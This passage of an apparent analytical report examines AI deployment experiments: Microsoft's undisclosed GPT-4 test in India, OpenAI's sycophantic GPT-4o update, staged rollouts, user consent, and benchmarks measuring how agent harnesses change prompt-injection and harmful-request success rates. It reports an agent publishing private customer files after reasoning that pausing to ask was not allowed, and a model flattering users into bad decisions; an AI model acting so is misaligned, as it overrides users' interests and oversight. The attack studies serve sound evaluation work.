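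The denial affected how people judged the accusation. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers who wanted jaw-dropping allegations that they would probably be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. The NZ Herald's copy of the story still contains the denial without the correction. If the denial was an honest mistake, Microsoft could not easily establish which model its users had received less than two years earlier. A company in that position would struggle to answer a regulator's questions about an experiment, even if it wanted to.

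In April 2026 the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a profile of OpenAI's chief executive by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It added an account of what OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the joint safety board, had known. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage in which an employee stops the director Tasha McCauley as she leaves a meeting and asks whether she knows about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

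Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the New Yorker article and adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test. If so, someone at OpenAI knew of the plan in advance, yet the safety board learned of the test from complaints about Bing. Madhyamam also wrongly states that Microsoft confirmed the test only after the New Yorker investigation. The updated New York Times article already included the confirmation in 2024.

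How the early GPT-4 behaved toward users in India is less clear. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that Microsoft was testing a chatbot there in November 2022 under the codename Sydney, and that users had already complained about it. Fortune (2023) describes hostile replies to one user months before the public launch. But Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. The hostile replies could have come from one of those models or from the early GPT-4, and outsiders have no records that would show which.

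Whichever model was responsible, Microsoft made poor use of the warning from the live test. In February 2023 the company opened the new Bing to a limited group of users, and the chatbot again became hostile or erratic in long conversations. It told Roose, the New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. It could have introduced that limit before the February launch if the complaints from India had reached people who took them seriously and could act on them.

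The safety board's later approval does not make up for the missing review. An early version of a model can behave differently from the one a board examines, and approval after a test cannot protect the people who were in it. The India test also shows why firms need to review small experiments separately from releases. Microsoft could truthfully write in 2023 that the board had reviewed GPT-4 before release, because the company did not regard the India test as the release.

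### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to everyone, even though it had carried out its planned checks, including an A/B test. The new version was much more sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people's mental health.

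OpenAI often develops and tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

One of the changes affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The total score is roughly a weighted sum of the signals. OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

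A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 2 points higher. With either new signal alone, the candid answer still scores 1 point higher overall, so testing each change separately reveals no problem. With both, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

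OpenAI did evaluate the combined model. The table follows the order in which the company lists its checks.

| Check | What it covers | How it dealt with the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared tasks | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to an experienced tester | Some testers thought the behaviour was "slightly" off, and some worried about tone and style |
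| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Had no specific measure of sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was yet part of the release process. The company also used its tests for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) mostly to track progress, so a poor result would not necessarily have stopped a launch.

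The staff who managed the release trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, partly because real users had liked the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test could provide only weak evidence about whether the model flattered users, because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train it. If the model had learned to win approval through flattery, that flattery would help it do well on the test. Someone who asks whether to leave a job and gets an enthusiastic yes may sincerely rate the answer highly that evening and regret the decision a month later, long after the test has ended.

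OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout monitoring use of the update and feedback on it. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, users had received the old model, the new model with its original prompt, the new model with a corrected prompt, and the old model again, all under the same product name.

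OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when A/B results are good, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first. These changes are sensible, but a sycophancy test only covers the fault OpenAI now knows about. Letting testers' doubts block a launch could help with faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.

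### Staged rollout as a safety measure

Microsoft executives defended the early release of Bing's chatbot by arguing that no laboratory could have found all its faults. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said that some things were "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios in 2023, "You have to get it out and test it with people". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Mehdi's remark, criticises this approach and argues that firms should keep products in the laboratory until they have fully tested them and made them safe.

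Scott and Mehdi were partly right. Before the February preview, Microsoft and OpenAI had put the new Bing through many rounds of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and other testers had looked for problems in ordinary use. The chatbot still surprised Microsoft when thousands of people talked to it for hours. No complex product could meet the standard of "fully tested" either. A firm that has finished its laboratory tests therefore still has good reason to start with a small share of users.

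A small launch is a safety measure only if the alternative is a large launch. In India, the alternative was to wait for the safety board, so Microsoft exposed fewer people than it would have with a full release, but more than if it had followed its own procedure.

The speed of a rollout also affects how many people a faulty update reaches. OpenAI gave the GPT-4o update to all users within about two days and recognised the problem two days after that. If it had held the update at 5% of users over the weekend, it might have taken longer to notice the problem because there would have been fewer complaints, but the other 95% would have avoided it. A firm should hold each stage at least until it expects any harm to have become visible. For bad advice about a job or a medicine, that could take weeks.

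Small exposure also makes rare faults hard to find. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose an agent destroys important data once in 10,000 sessions on average. A test with 3,000 sessions has a 26% chance of including at least one such case. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 sessions, which would include three cases on average.

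To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare fault in live use, a firm has to run enough sessions to expect about three occurrences, no matter how rare the fault is. It will need more sessions if users do not report the fault or if staff mistake the first case for an unrelated error. Finding a bug justifies three garbled answers, but not three destroyed customer databases. Live experiments are a good way to find faults that are common, easy to notice and easy to undo. For severe and irreversible faults, a firm should use simulated systems and copies of data, where the agent can fail as often as necessary.

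Attacks are even harder to study in an A/B test. An arm may be very vulnerable to instructions planted in a web page, but if no attacker targets its few thousand users during the two weeks of the test, it will look as safe as the other arms. The product might then reach millions of users and attract attackers for the first time. Good results from a limited launch are weak evidence of resistance to attack unless the firm also runs its own attacks on the system.

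A product-wide average can also hide serious harm in a small experimental arm. Suppose a product has a million users, 10,000 of them in the arm, and an agent makes a damaging mistake in 0.1% of ordinary sessions and 2% of sessions in the arm. If everyone uses the product equally often, the overall rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%, which staff could easily dismiss as noise even though people in the arm face 20 times the usual risk. Firms can avoid overlooking such harm by monitoring each arm separately and deciding before the test what result will end it.

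Defenders of experiments could answer that random assignment is fair, because every user had the same chance of being in the bad arm, and that it does less total harm than releasing the change to everyone. This is a good answer when the worst outcome is a slow or unhelpful reply. It is less persuasive when one person may lose a year's work, because that person's loss is no smaller when few others share it. A firm could limit such losses by giving the agent the same permission checks in every arm and the same sandbox, which restricts what it can reach on the computer. The firm would vary only things that cannot weaken these protections.

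### Consent and the dislike of experiments

Nobody asked the users in these three cases whether they wanted to take part. In medical research, doctors normally have to explain an experiment to patients and get their agreement. Technology firms usually rely on general terms of service instead. Facebook did so in 2012, when it spent a week changing the mix of positive and negative posts shown to 689,003 users to study the effect on their mood. Many people were angry when the researchers published the results in 2014, although Facebook routinely altered what users saw for commercial reasons.

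Psychologists have since studied whether people object to experiments as such. Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety steps and can print the list on their badges or on a wall poster. Participants tended to accept either measure when the director imposed it on everyone, but more objected when the director randomly assigned patients to the two measures to learn which worked better.

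By contrast, *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) found in six studies that participants judged a corporate experiment to be about as acceptable as the worst policy it contained, or more so. If they approved of every policy in an experiment, they usually approved of the experiment too, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes or a lack of consent. On this account, users were angry at Facebook for making people's feeds gloomier, and would have been at least as angry if it had done so to everyone.

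Researchers disagree partly about what to compare an experiment with. People can rate an experiment below the average of its two arms without rating it below the worse one, and they may also disagree about which arm is worse. Heck and colleagues (2020) addressed this by asking the same people about the policies and the experiment. Some objected to an experiment even though they approved of both policies. Some people therefore do seem to dislike experiments themselves, but the size of this effect depends on the scenario and on how researchers measure it.

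Firms can use these findings in their defence. If Anthropic had capped every user's plans at 40 lines without a test, more people would have had short plans, nobody would have learned whether the cap helped, and people might not have complained about experimentation. If the public punishes firms for running tests but ignores untested changes, it encourages them to stop testing.

That defence works best for two versions that users would both accept. The participants in these studies read descriptions of each policy, whereas the users of Bing and ChatGPT did not know what they were getting. The favourable ratings of GPT-4o do not show that users accepted a model that flattered them into bad decisions, because they had not been told of that effect and could not easily see it. Mislavsky and colleagues' result suggests that a firm would do better to ask whether users would accept each arm as the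 normal product if they knew what it did.

Anthropic's study of dangerous commands suggests how a firm can get people's consent without spoiling the comparison. The testers were paid and had agreed to take part, but they did not know which behaviour the researchers were studying. This let Anthropic measure safety directly without showing dangerous commands to unsuspecting customers. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous actions, while the testers refused 13.6%. Paid testers may be less careful than people working on their own projects, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary use.

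Limited launches need even less secrecy. Ghosh (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Most Powerful Model Is Out Of Reach For Users* that when OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, it announced that they would first be available only in a restricted preview. Volunteers and selected customers may use a product differently from other users, so such a preview can miss faults that a random sample would reveal. A firm can deal with that by following the preview with a slow general rollout that it also announces.

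Asking for consent to every experiment would be impractical, because large firms run many at once and most concern details such as the wording of a button. Users would soon approve the requests without reading them, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. For minor changes, a general notice that the firm runs experiments is enough, apart from any legal duties on real-world testing. When an arm changes what an agent may do or what its user can check, firms should tell the people in that arm what is different and let them leave it, even if the firms do not adopt the fuller notice and ethics review that some critics propose. A Claude Code user who knew about the 40-line cap could have asked the agent to list every file it meant to delete before approving the plan.

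## Whether a change of configuration changes safety

The Claude Code users whose plans Anthropic capped at 40 lines had the same model as other users but a different configuration. A safety test of one configuration supports a claim about another only if the difference between them has little effect on how safely the agent behaves. In 2026 several research groups measured such effects by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. Some found that the harness made almost no difference on average, while others found models that attackers could manipulate several times as often in one harness as in another. These results are compatible because large changes in opposite directions for individual models can cancel out in the average.

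### Small effects on average

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and in three simple harnesses. The ReAct harness lets the model reason in a loop and use small tools such as a calculator. The multi-agent harness adds a critic, a second call to the same model that reviews the answer. The map-reduce harness has the model split the question into parts, answer each separately and combine the results.

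Without a harness, 75.9% of answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent harness and 68.6% with map-reduce. Before collecting the data, Gringras had decided to treat differences of up to 2 percentage points as negligible, and ReAct and the multi-agent harness both stayed within that margin.

The harness explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. A harness can seriously affect safety and still explain little of the variation, because Gringras calculated these shares across individual answers, which are either safe or unsafe and differ for many other reasons, such as the difficulty of the question. Map-reduce, for example, produced one extra unsafe answer in every 14, which would be a serious fault in a product.

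*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday work. It gave 12 models 100 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic, in folders with a median of 188 files, some outdated or contradictory. The models ran in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task at each level. One model did not run in one harness, leaving 53,100 runs. Graders checked whether the work was correct and whether the agent had avoided prohibited steps, such as revealing a private calendar entry in the reply to the clinic.

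Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of runs. Among the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, the choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in this failure rate and the choice of harness for 4.7%. The average rate ranged from 14.5% in Codex to 17.5% in Claude Code.

Even this gap was mostly an artefact of runs in which the agent left no files. An empty result fails every criterion, including safety criteria that require the agent to mention something. When Koc and colleagues excluded these runs, the five harness averages lay between 14.3% and 14.7%. This is good evidence that these harnesses, on average, do not make agents more careless in ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the study mostly covers mistakes an agent can make without anyone trying to mislead it.

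Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in *ACTBENCH*, using 300 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless version and a version in which an attacker had altered material that the agent would read. Over 24,000 runs, they compared 15 models in one harness, OpenClaw, and then one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in six harnesses. Attack success ranged from 10.1% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 94.4% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) across models, and from 73.7% (QwenPaw) to 94.4% (OpenClaw) across harnesses. They concluded that results vary more between models than between harnesses.

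This comparison is biased toward finding a small harness effect, because the researchers varied the harness only for the most vulnerable of their 15 models. That model fell for nearly every attack, so a worse harness could hardly raise its attack success rate. It would have been more informative to also test Claude Opus 4.8 in all six harnesses, since its attack success rate could have risen by up to 90 points.

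### Large effects on particular models

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 51 pairs of a model and a harness, compared with 20 in ACTBENCH. It has 212 programming tasks that contain a safety risk, such as a dependency that leaks passwords when the agent installs it. An incompetent agent can look safe on such a task because it never reaches the installation. The researchers therefore gave each task a harmless version that requires the same work, and counted a risky task only if the agent had completed the harmless version in all four attempts. A program, rather than an AI judge, checked whether the harm had occurred, for example by looking for the leaked password on the receiving server.

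Over 86,496 trials, the largest difference was for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its attack success rate was 28.4% in a minimal harness called Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex. It completed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks in both harnesses, so a difference in competence cannot explain the gap. Most other models varied much less. Kimi K3 ranged from 36.5% to 43.6% across the five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 20.9% to 28.7% across four. An attack counts as successful if the agent caused harm in any of four attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

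The weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B, caused harm on at least 89% of tasks in every harness. Feng and colleagues found that the harness generally mattered more for stronger models, which supports the objection to testing harnesses only with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found similarly large differences using 128 cases in which an untrusted file or message is meant to divert the agent from a harmless task. The study tested 14 model-harness pairs and ran every case three times. The table gives attack success rates for the four models tested in all three harnesses.

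| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

A firm that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw would conclude that they were about equally safe. In Hermes, attacks succeeded almost three times as often on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on GLM-5.2. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes.

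Adding a harness to a model that had none can change its behaviour even more. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a harness and then in each of five harnesses built for scientific research. They sampled three answers to each plain request and counted the request as successful if any answer was harmful.

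Without a harness, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to one of the 50 plain requests (2%). The rate was 72% in a harness called DrugAgent, 24% in Biomni, 20% in ChemToolAgent, 4% in CACTUS and 2% in STELLA. The newer GPT-6 Luna showed no increase in any of the five. But when an attack adapted to the model's replies, harnesses raised its success rate against GPT-6 Luna from 2% to between 8% and 30%, and against GPT-5.5 from 2% to between 38% and 60%. Harnesses sometimes lowered the success rate, as when CACTUS reduced it from 56% to 36% for the same attack on GPT-5.2.

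The study is so small that a difference of 2 points means a single request, and Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once on each system. Small differences between harnesses could therefore be chance, but a change of 70 points is far too large for that. A better objection is that the harmful answers may not have worked. AI judges rather than chemists assessed them, and DrugAgent also reduced GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62% to 28%, so some of its chemistry was probably wrong. That would make the answers less dangerous, but the model still attempted to help with requests that it refused on its own.

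OpenAI reported in 2026 that one unsafe tendency could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran in the production harness instead of a research harness. Such ratios are hard to compare with the percentage points in the other studies. If an agent misbehaves in one run in 100 under the research harness and one in 10,000 in production, the rate falls 100-fold but by less than one percentage point. A benchmark with a few hundred cases would usually miss this difference, although it would matter a great deal in a product with millions of users.

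Developers can use this finding to answer outside critics, who may test a model in a harness that no customer has and report a danger that the product largely prevents. But the finding also limits what developers can claim. If the production harness provides most of the protection, changing the harness can remove that protection, and earlier test results would then no longer describe the product.

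### Interaction between model and harness

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Gringras's sycophancy results are a clear example. The table gives the share of answers in which each model resisted agreeing with the user, on about 500 questions per model.

| Model | Without a harness | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
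| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

If map-reduce affected every model equally, each score would rise by about 0.4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 would go from 49.0% to 49.4%, but it fell to 32.2%, 17.2 points below that prediction. Llama 4 scored 18.4 points above its predicted score. Map-reduce looks harmless in the bottom row alone, even though it greatly lowered the score of the model that had resisted best without it.

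The ShellBench percentages come from an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a table of scores into a share for the model, a share for the harness and a remainder. The harness's share depends only on each harness's average score across models. If switching harnesses raises one model's score by 18 points and lowers another's by 17, the average hardly moves, so nearly all of that variation goes into the remainder, along with chance differences between runs.

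In the next table, the ShellBench shares are calculated from figures that Koc and colleagues published. The other rows use the same calculation on the published scores of models that ran in every harness listed.

| Scores | Model | Harness | Remainder | Largest difference for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues: 11 models, 5 harnesses | 75.5% | 4.7% | 19.8% | 15.7 points |
| Feng and colleagues: 7 models, 5 harnesses | 92.5% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 48.6 points |
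| Bai and colleagues: 4 models, 3 harnesses | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 42.1 points |
| Gringras, sycophancy: 5 models, with and without map-reduce | 66.8% | 0.1% | 33.1% | 18.8 points |

The harness accounts for only 1.4% of the variation in the scores from Feng and colleagues, even though those scores contain the largest difference for a single model, 48.6 points for GLM-5.3. The other six models in that row moved by 7 to 15 points. One exceptional pair of model and harness has little effect on the average for Codex compared with the differences between models, whose average attack success rates ranged from 25% to 94%.

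The model's share also depends on which models the researchers include. Adding a few very weak models increases the variation between models and makes the harness look less important. In Koc and colleagues' pass rates, which combine correctness and safety, the harness explained 0.36% of the variation among all 11 models but 16.5% among the best five. The second figure is closer to the situation of a firm choosing between strong models for a product.

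These percentages are therefore more useful to a buyer than to an evaluator. A buyer who can pick any model should usually concentrate on the choice of model, because it makes the larger difference in all four rows. An evaluator who has tested one configuration of a product needs to know how much the same model's results can change under another configuration, and the last column is the relevant one for that.

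That column has its own bias, because it reports the most extreme model in each study, and chance tends to inflate the most extreme of many results. In ShellBench, empty results inflate it too. Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed a safety criterion in 10.3% of runs in Codex and 26.0% in Claude Code, but attackers did not cause this 15.7-point difference. The model left no files in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, which could account for the whole difference. The gaps for the two GLM models are much more reliable, since both models completed harmless work about equally well in the harnesses compared.

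In the better-controlled studies, most models moved by less than 15 points, so testing one configuration is usually a fair guide to the others. But nobody knew beforehand that GLM-5.3 would be the exception. Until researchers can predict which pairs of model and configuration will behave unusually, an evaluator can't assume that an untested pair will be typical.

### What in the harness makes the difference

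The studies mostly replaced whole harnesses, so they give only partial evidence about causes. The best-documented cause is missing information. In Gringras's map-reduce harness, the model usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question into parts, so the calls that worked on those parts had to answer without them. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions from the truthfulness and bias tests, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their lost safety score, and Llama 4 recovered none.

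Part of the fall in scores under map-reduce was thus a problem with the test. Some models were answering a damaged question and had not necessarily become more biased or less truthful. In a real product, though, the same mechanism could remove a user's instruction not to touch a certain folder, which would be a safety problem.

The wording of the harness's instructions can also change test scores by itself. In another of Gringras's experiments, a harness made the same four calls to the model with either mild or strong instructions to review the answer. All six models were less accurate on the bias test with strong instructions to look for bias than with mild ones, by 1.0 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.6 points for Mistral Large 2. The models had become too cautious. When the passage did contain the answer, they replied 31.6% of the time that it could not be determined, compared with 9.4%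 without the harness. But on the truthfulness test, strong instructions to look for common misconceptions led to higher scores than mild ones, by up to 12.0 points for DeepSeek V3.2.

Gringras presents these results as descriptive and did not run the planned statistical tests on them. They are still among the most useful for judging feature flags, because a flag can easily swap one paragraph of instructions for another. They also suggest that a developer cannot tell from an instruction's wording whether it will raise or lower a safety score, since an instruction to avoid bias made every model do worse on the bias test.

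Feng and colleagues describe instructions that weakened a model's caution. The Codex system prompt instructs the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved". In one run, a user asked Kimi K3 to make private customer-support files downloadable without a login. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that the harness required it to work autonomously and had approvals set to "never", so "stopping to ask for confirmation isn't really an option". It published the files. In another run with the same instructions, Kimi K3 decided that they did not override its judgement about safety and stopped.

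The researchers had turned off approvals so that the agents could work without a human. A permission setting determines which actions the harness blocks, but it can also change which actions the model treats as permitted. However, the example does not establish why GLM-5.3 did so badly in Codex, and Kimi K3's overall attack success rate there was only slightly higher than elsewhere.

Memory is another likely cause. Yao and colleagues scored each type of attack from 0 to 1 by how much of its goal the attacker achieved. For attacks that plant false information in the agent's memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score ranged from 0.24 to 0.98 depending on the harness. For attacks that trick the agent into misusing a tool, it was at least 0.91 in all six harnesses. Harnesses differ in what they store and how they later show it to the model, which may explain why they matter more for memory attacks. If a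 product's maker can turn on long-term memory with a flag, an overall attack success rate could hide most of the resulting change in safety.

### How scoring affects the comparison

Most of these studies use a language model to judge whether an agent behaved safely, and these judges make mistakes. For 360 runs, Bai and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts on whether an attack succeeded with fixed checks of what had happened, and the two agreed 89.7% of the time. Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the people agreed with the judge on 89.9% of 278 decisions.

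On safety criteria, the human graders confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. The sample is small, but it suggests that the judge was too strict and that agents in ShellBench may have been safer than the 15.7% failure rate implies. Koc and colleagues also had the judge grade 40 unchanged pieces of work several times, and it gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

When a researcher compares two harnesses, many of the judge's mistakes cancel out if it makes the same ones in both, but mistakes that depend on the harness can create a false difference. Suppose agents in both harnesses behave unsafely in exactly 10% of runs, and the judge catches every case. One harness produces short answers and the other long ones, and the judge wrongly fails 2% of safe short answers and 8% of safe long ones. The measured failure rates would be 11.8% and 17.2%, so the researcher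 would report a difference of 5.4 points even though the true rates are equal.

Something similar happened in an early version of Gringras's study, which used a program that searched for particular words to decide whether a model had refused a request. Agents often discuss a request at length before refusing it, and the program could misclassify that discussion as partial compliance. Gringras later replaced the word search with an AI judge. Keeping the word search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

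The form of the question had as large an effect as most harnesses did. Gringras gave five models the same 220 items as both multiple-choice and open questions. The models resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open answers. The gap was 33 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 points for GPT-5.2. As a result, GPT-5.2 came first on the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the open one. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

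Even the way researchers summarise scores can change a ranking. Yao and colleagues count an attack as successful if it scores above 0.8. By that measure, QwenPaw was the safest of their six harnesses: 73.7% of attacks succeeded there, compared with 76.2% in OpenAgent. By average score, OpenAgent was the safest and QwenPaw came fifth. Attacks in QwenPaw apparently fell short of the threshold more often but still achieved much of what the attacker wanted.

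A developer that compares two configurations should fix the questions, the judge and the scoring rule before seeing any results, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each configuration separately. Programmatic checks, like those in V3AST-Bench, are better where the harm leaves evidence a program can detect. The 48.6-point gap for GLM-5.3 is convincing partly because it didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

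### From whole harnesses to single flags

These six studies compare complete harnesses, which differ in instructions, tools, memory and control loop at once. None of them switches a real feature flag on and off in a commercial product. Two users of the same version of Claude Code have much more similar configurations than Codex and Mini-SWE-agent do.

In the closest test, Lee and colleagues switched off parts of two scientific harnesses and repeated the adaptive attack. Against GPT-5.5 in STELLA, the attack succeeded on 54% of requests with the full harness, 52% without external tools and 56% without memory. Against the same model in Biomni, removing tools raised the rate from 56% to 60%. Against GPT-6 Luna in Biomni, it lowered the rate from 28% to 22%. Each change was 2 to 6 points, or one to three requests out of 50, so most or all of them could be due to chance.

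This is mild evidence that single components matter less than the whole. It is still unclear what raised GPT-5.5's rate from 2% to more than 50%, because the increase persisted whichever component the researchers removed. Several components may each be enough to cause it, or the cause may be something they left in place, such as the instructions. The components are also hard to separate. For example, STELLA needs its code interpreter to write its final answer, so it kept the interpreter when its external tools were off.

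A maker can also change a model's reasoning effort without replacing the harness. In ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at the lowest effort and 48.9% at the highest, a much larger difference than switching harnesses made. But an attempt had to meet every correctness and safety criterion to pass, so the pass rates do not show how much of the improvement was in safety.

There is reason to expect smaller effects from flags than from the most extreme model-harness pairs in these studies. Makers adjust their harnesses to their own models, and neither company designed the combination of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 had its lowest attack success rate in Anthropic's Claude Code, and its rate in other harnesses was at most 8 points higher. But a maker's own harness is not always the safest, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had their highest attack success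 rates in Codex.

Some flags control the same protections that researchers removed. Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code with its permission checks skipped and Codex without approvals or its built-in sandbox, and they warn that their results do not describe the products under stricter settings. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic can disable from its servers, could matter more than any difference they measured. The commercial harnesses in these studies may not have been fully constant either. Koc and colleagues report using Claude Code 2.1.292, but a version number does not determine the values of flags that the program fetches.

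A direct test would keep the model, program version and every other flag the same, switch one flag, and run the same risky tasks many times in both settings. Anyone could start with Codex CLI, whose flags users can change. For flags that a company controls from its servers, an outside researcher would need the company to set the values. Researchers would also have to test some flags together, because a memory feature that is safe when the agent asks for approval may be dangerous when the agent acts without asking.

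## How many configurations testing can cover

No evaluator can test every combination of flags in a large product. One outside count found 44 internal flags in Claude Code. If each flag is either on or off and users can get any combination, there are 2⁴⁴ (about 17.6 trillion) configurations, which would take about 557,000 years to check at one per second.

A small number of well-chosen configurations can still cover a lot, because each one tests many combinations of settings at once. A single configuration of 44 flags tests 946 pairs of settings, such as "memory on, confirmations off". How much this helps depends on how many flags have to combine to cause a failure, and how often that combination causes it.

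### Covering arrays

A covering array for pairs is a list of configurations in which every pair of flags appears in all four combinations: both on, both off, and each on without the other. The array below covers four flags.

| Configuration | Memory | Auto-approval | Subagents | Web access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On | On |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | Off |
| 3 | Off | On | Off | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off | On | Off |
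| 5 | Off | Off | Off | On |

You can check this with any two columns. Both flags are on in configuration 1, each is on alone in one other configuration, and both are off in the remaining two. Testing every combination of four flags would take 16 configurations instead of five.

The same design works for 44 flags with nine configurations. Every flag is on in the first configuration and in three of the other eight. There are 56 ways to choose three from eight, so each flag can have a different set of three. For any two flags, each is therefore on at least once while the other is off. Their two sets cover at most six of the eight configurations, so both flags are off in at least two.

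Eight configurations would not be enough. The largest number of flags that *m* configurations can cover in pairs, for *m* of at least 4, is

C(*m* − 1, ⌊*m*/2⌋ − 1),

where ⌊*m*/2⌋ is half of *m* rounded down and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, credit this result to Katona and to Kleitman and Spencer. It gives C(7, 3) = 35 flags for eight configurations and C(8, 3) = 56 for nine. Additional flags cost very little. The 155 active flags that Tërnava counted in Kubernetes would need 11 configurations, and GitLab's 403 would need 12.

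Covering three flags at a time takes at least 18 configurations, because those with a given flag on must cover every pair of the other 43 flags, and so must those with it off. A bound that Choi and colleagues quote from Roux implies that 27 are enough. Repeating the argument for the minimum gives the later rows of this table.

| Flags covered together | Configurations needed for 44 flags |
|---|---|
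| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 to 27 |
| 4 | At least 36 |
| 6 | At least 144 |
| 44 | 17.6 trillion |

### How many settings combine to cause a fault

In 1999, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to study how many conditions must coincide for ordinary software to fail. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) collects the results for six kinds of system. The table gives the share of failures that a given number of conditions, or fewer, could trigger.

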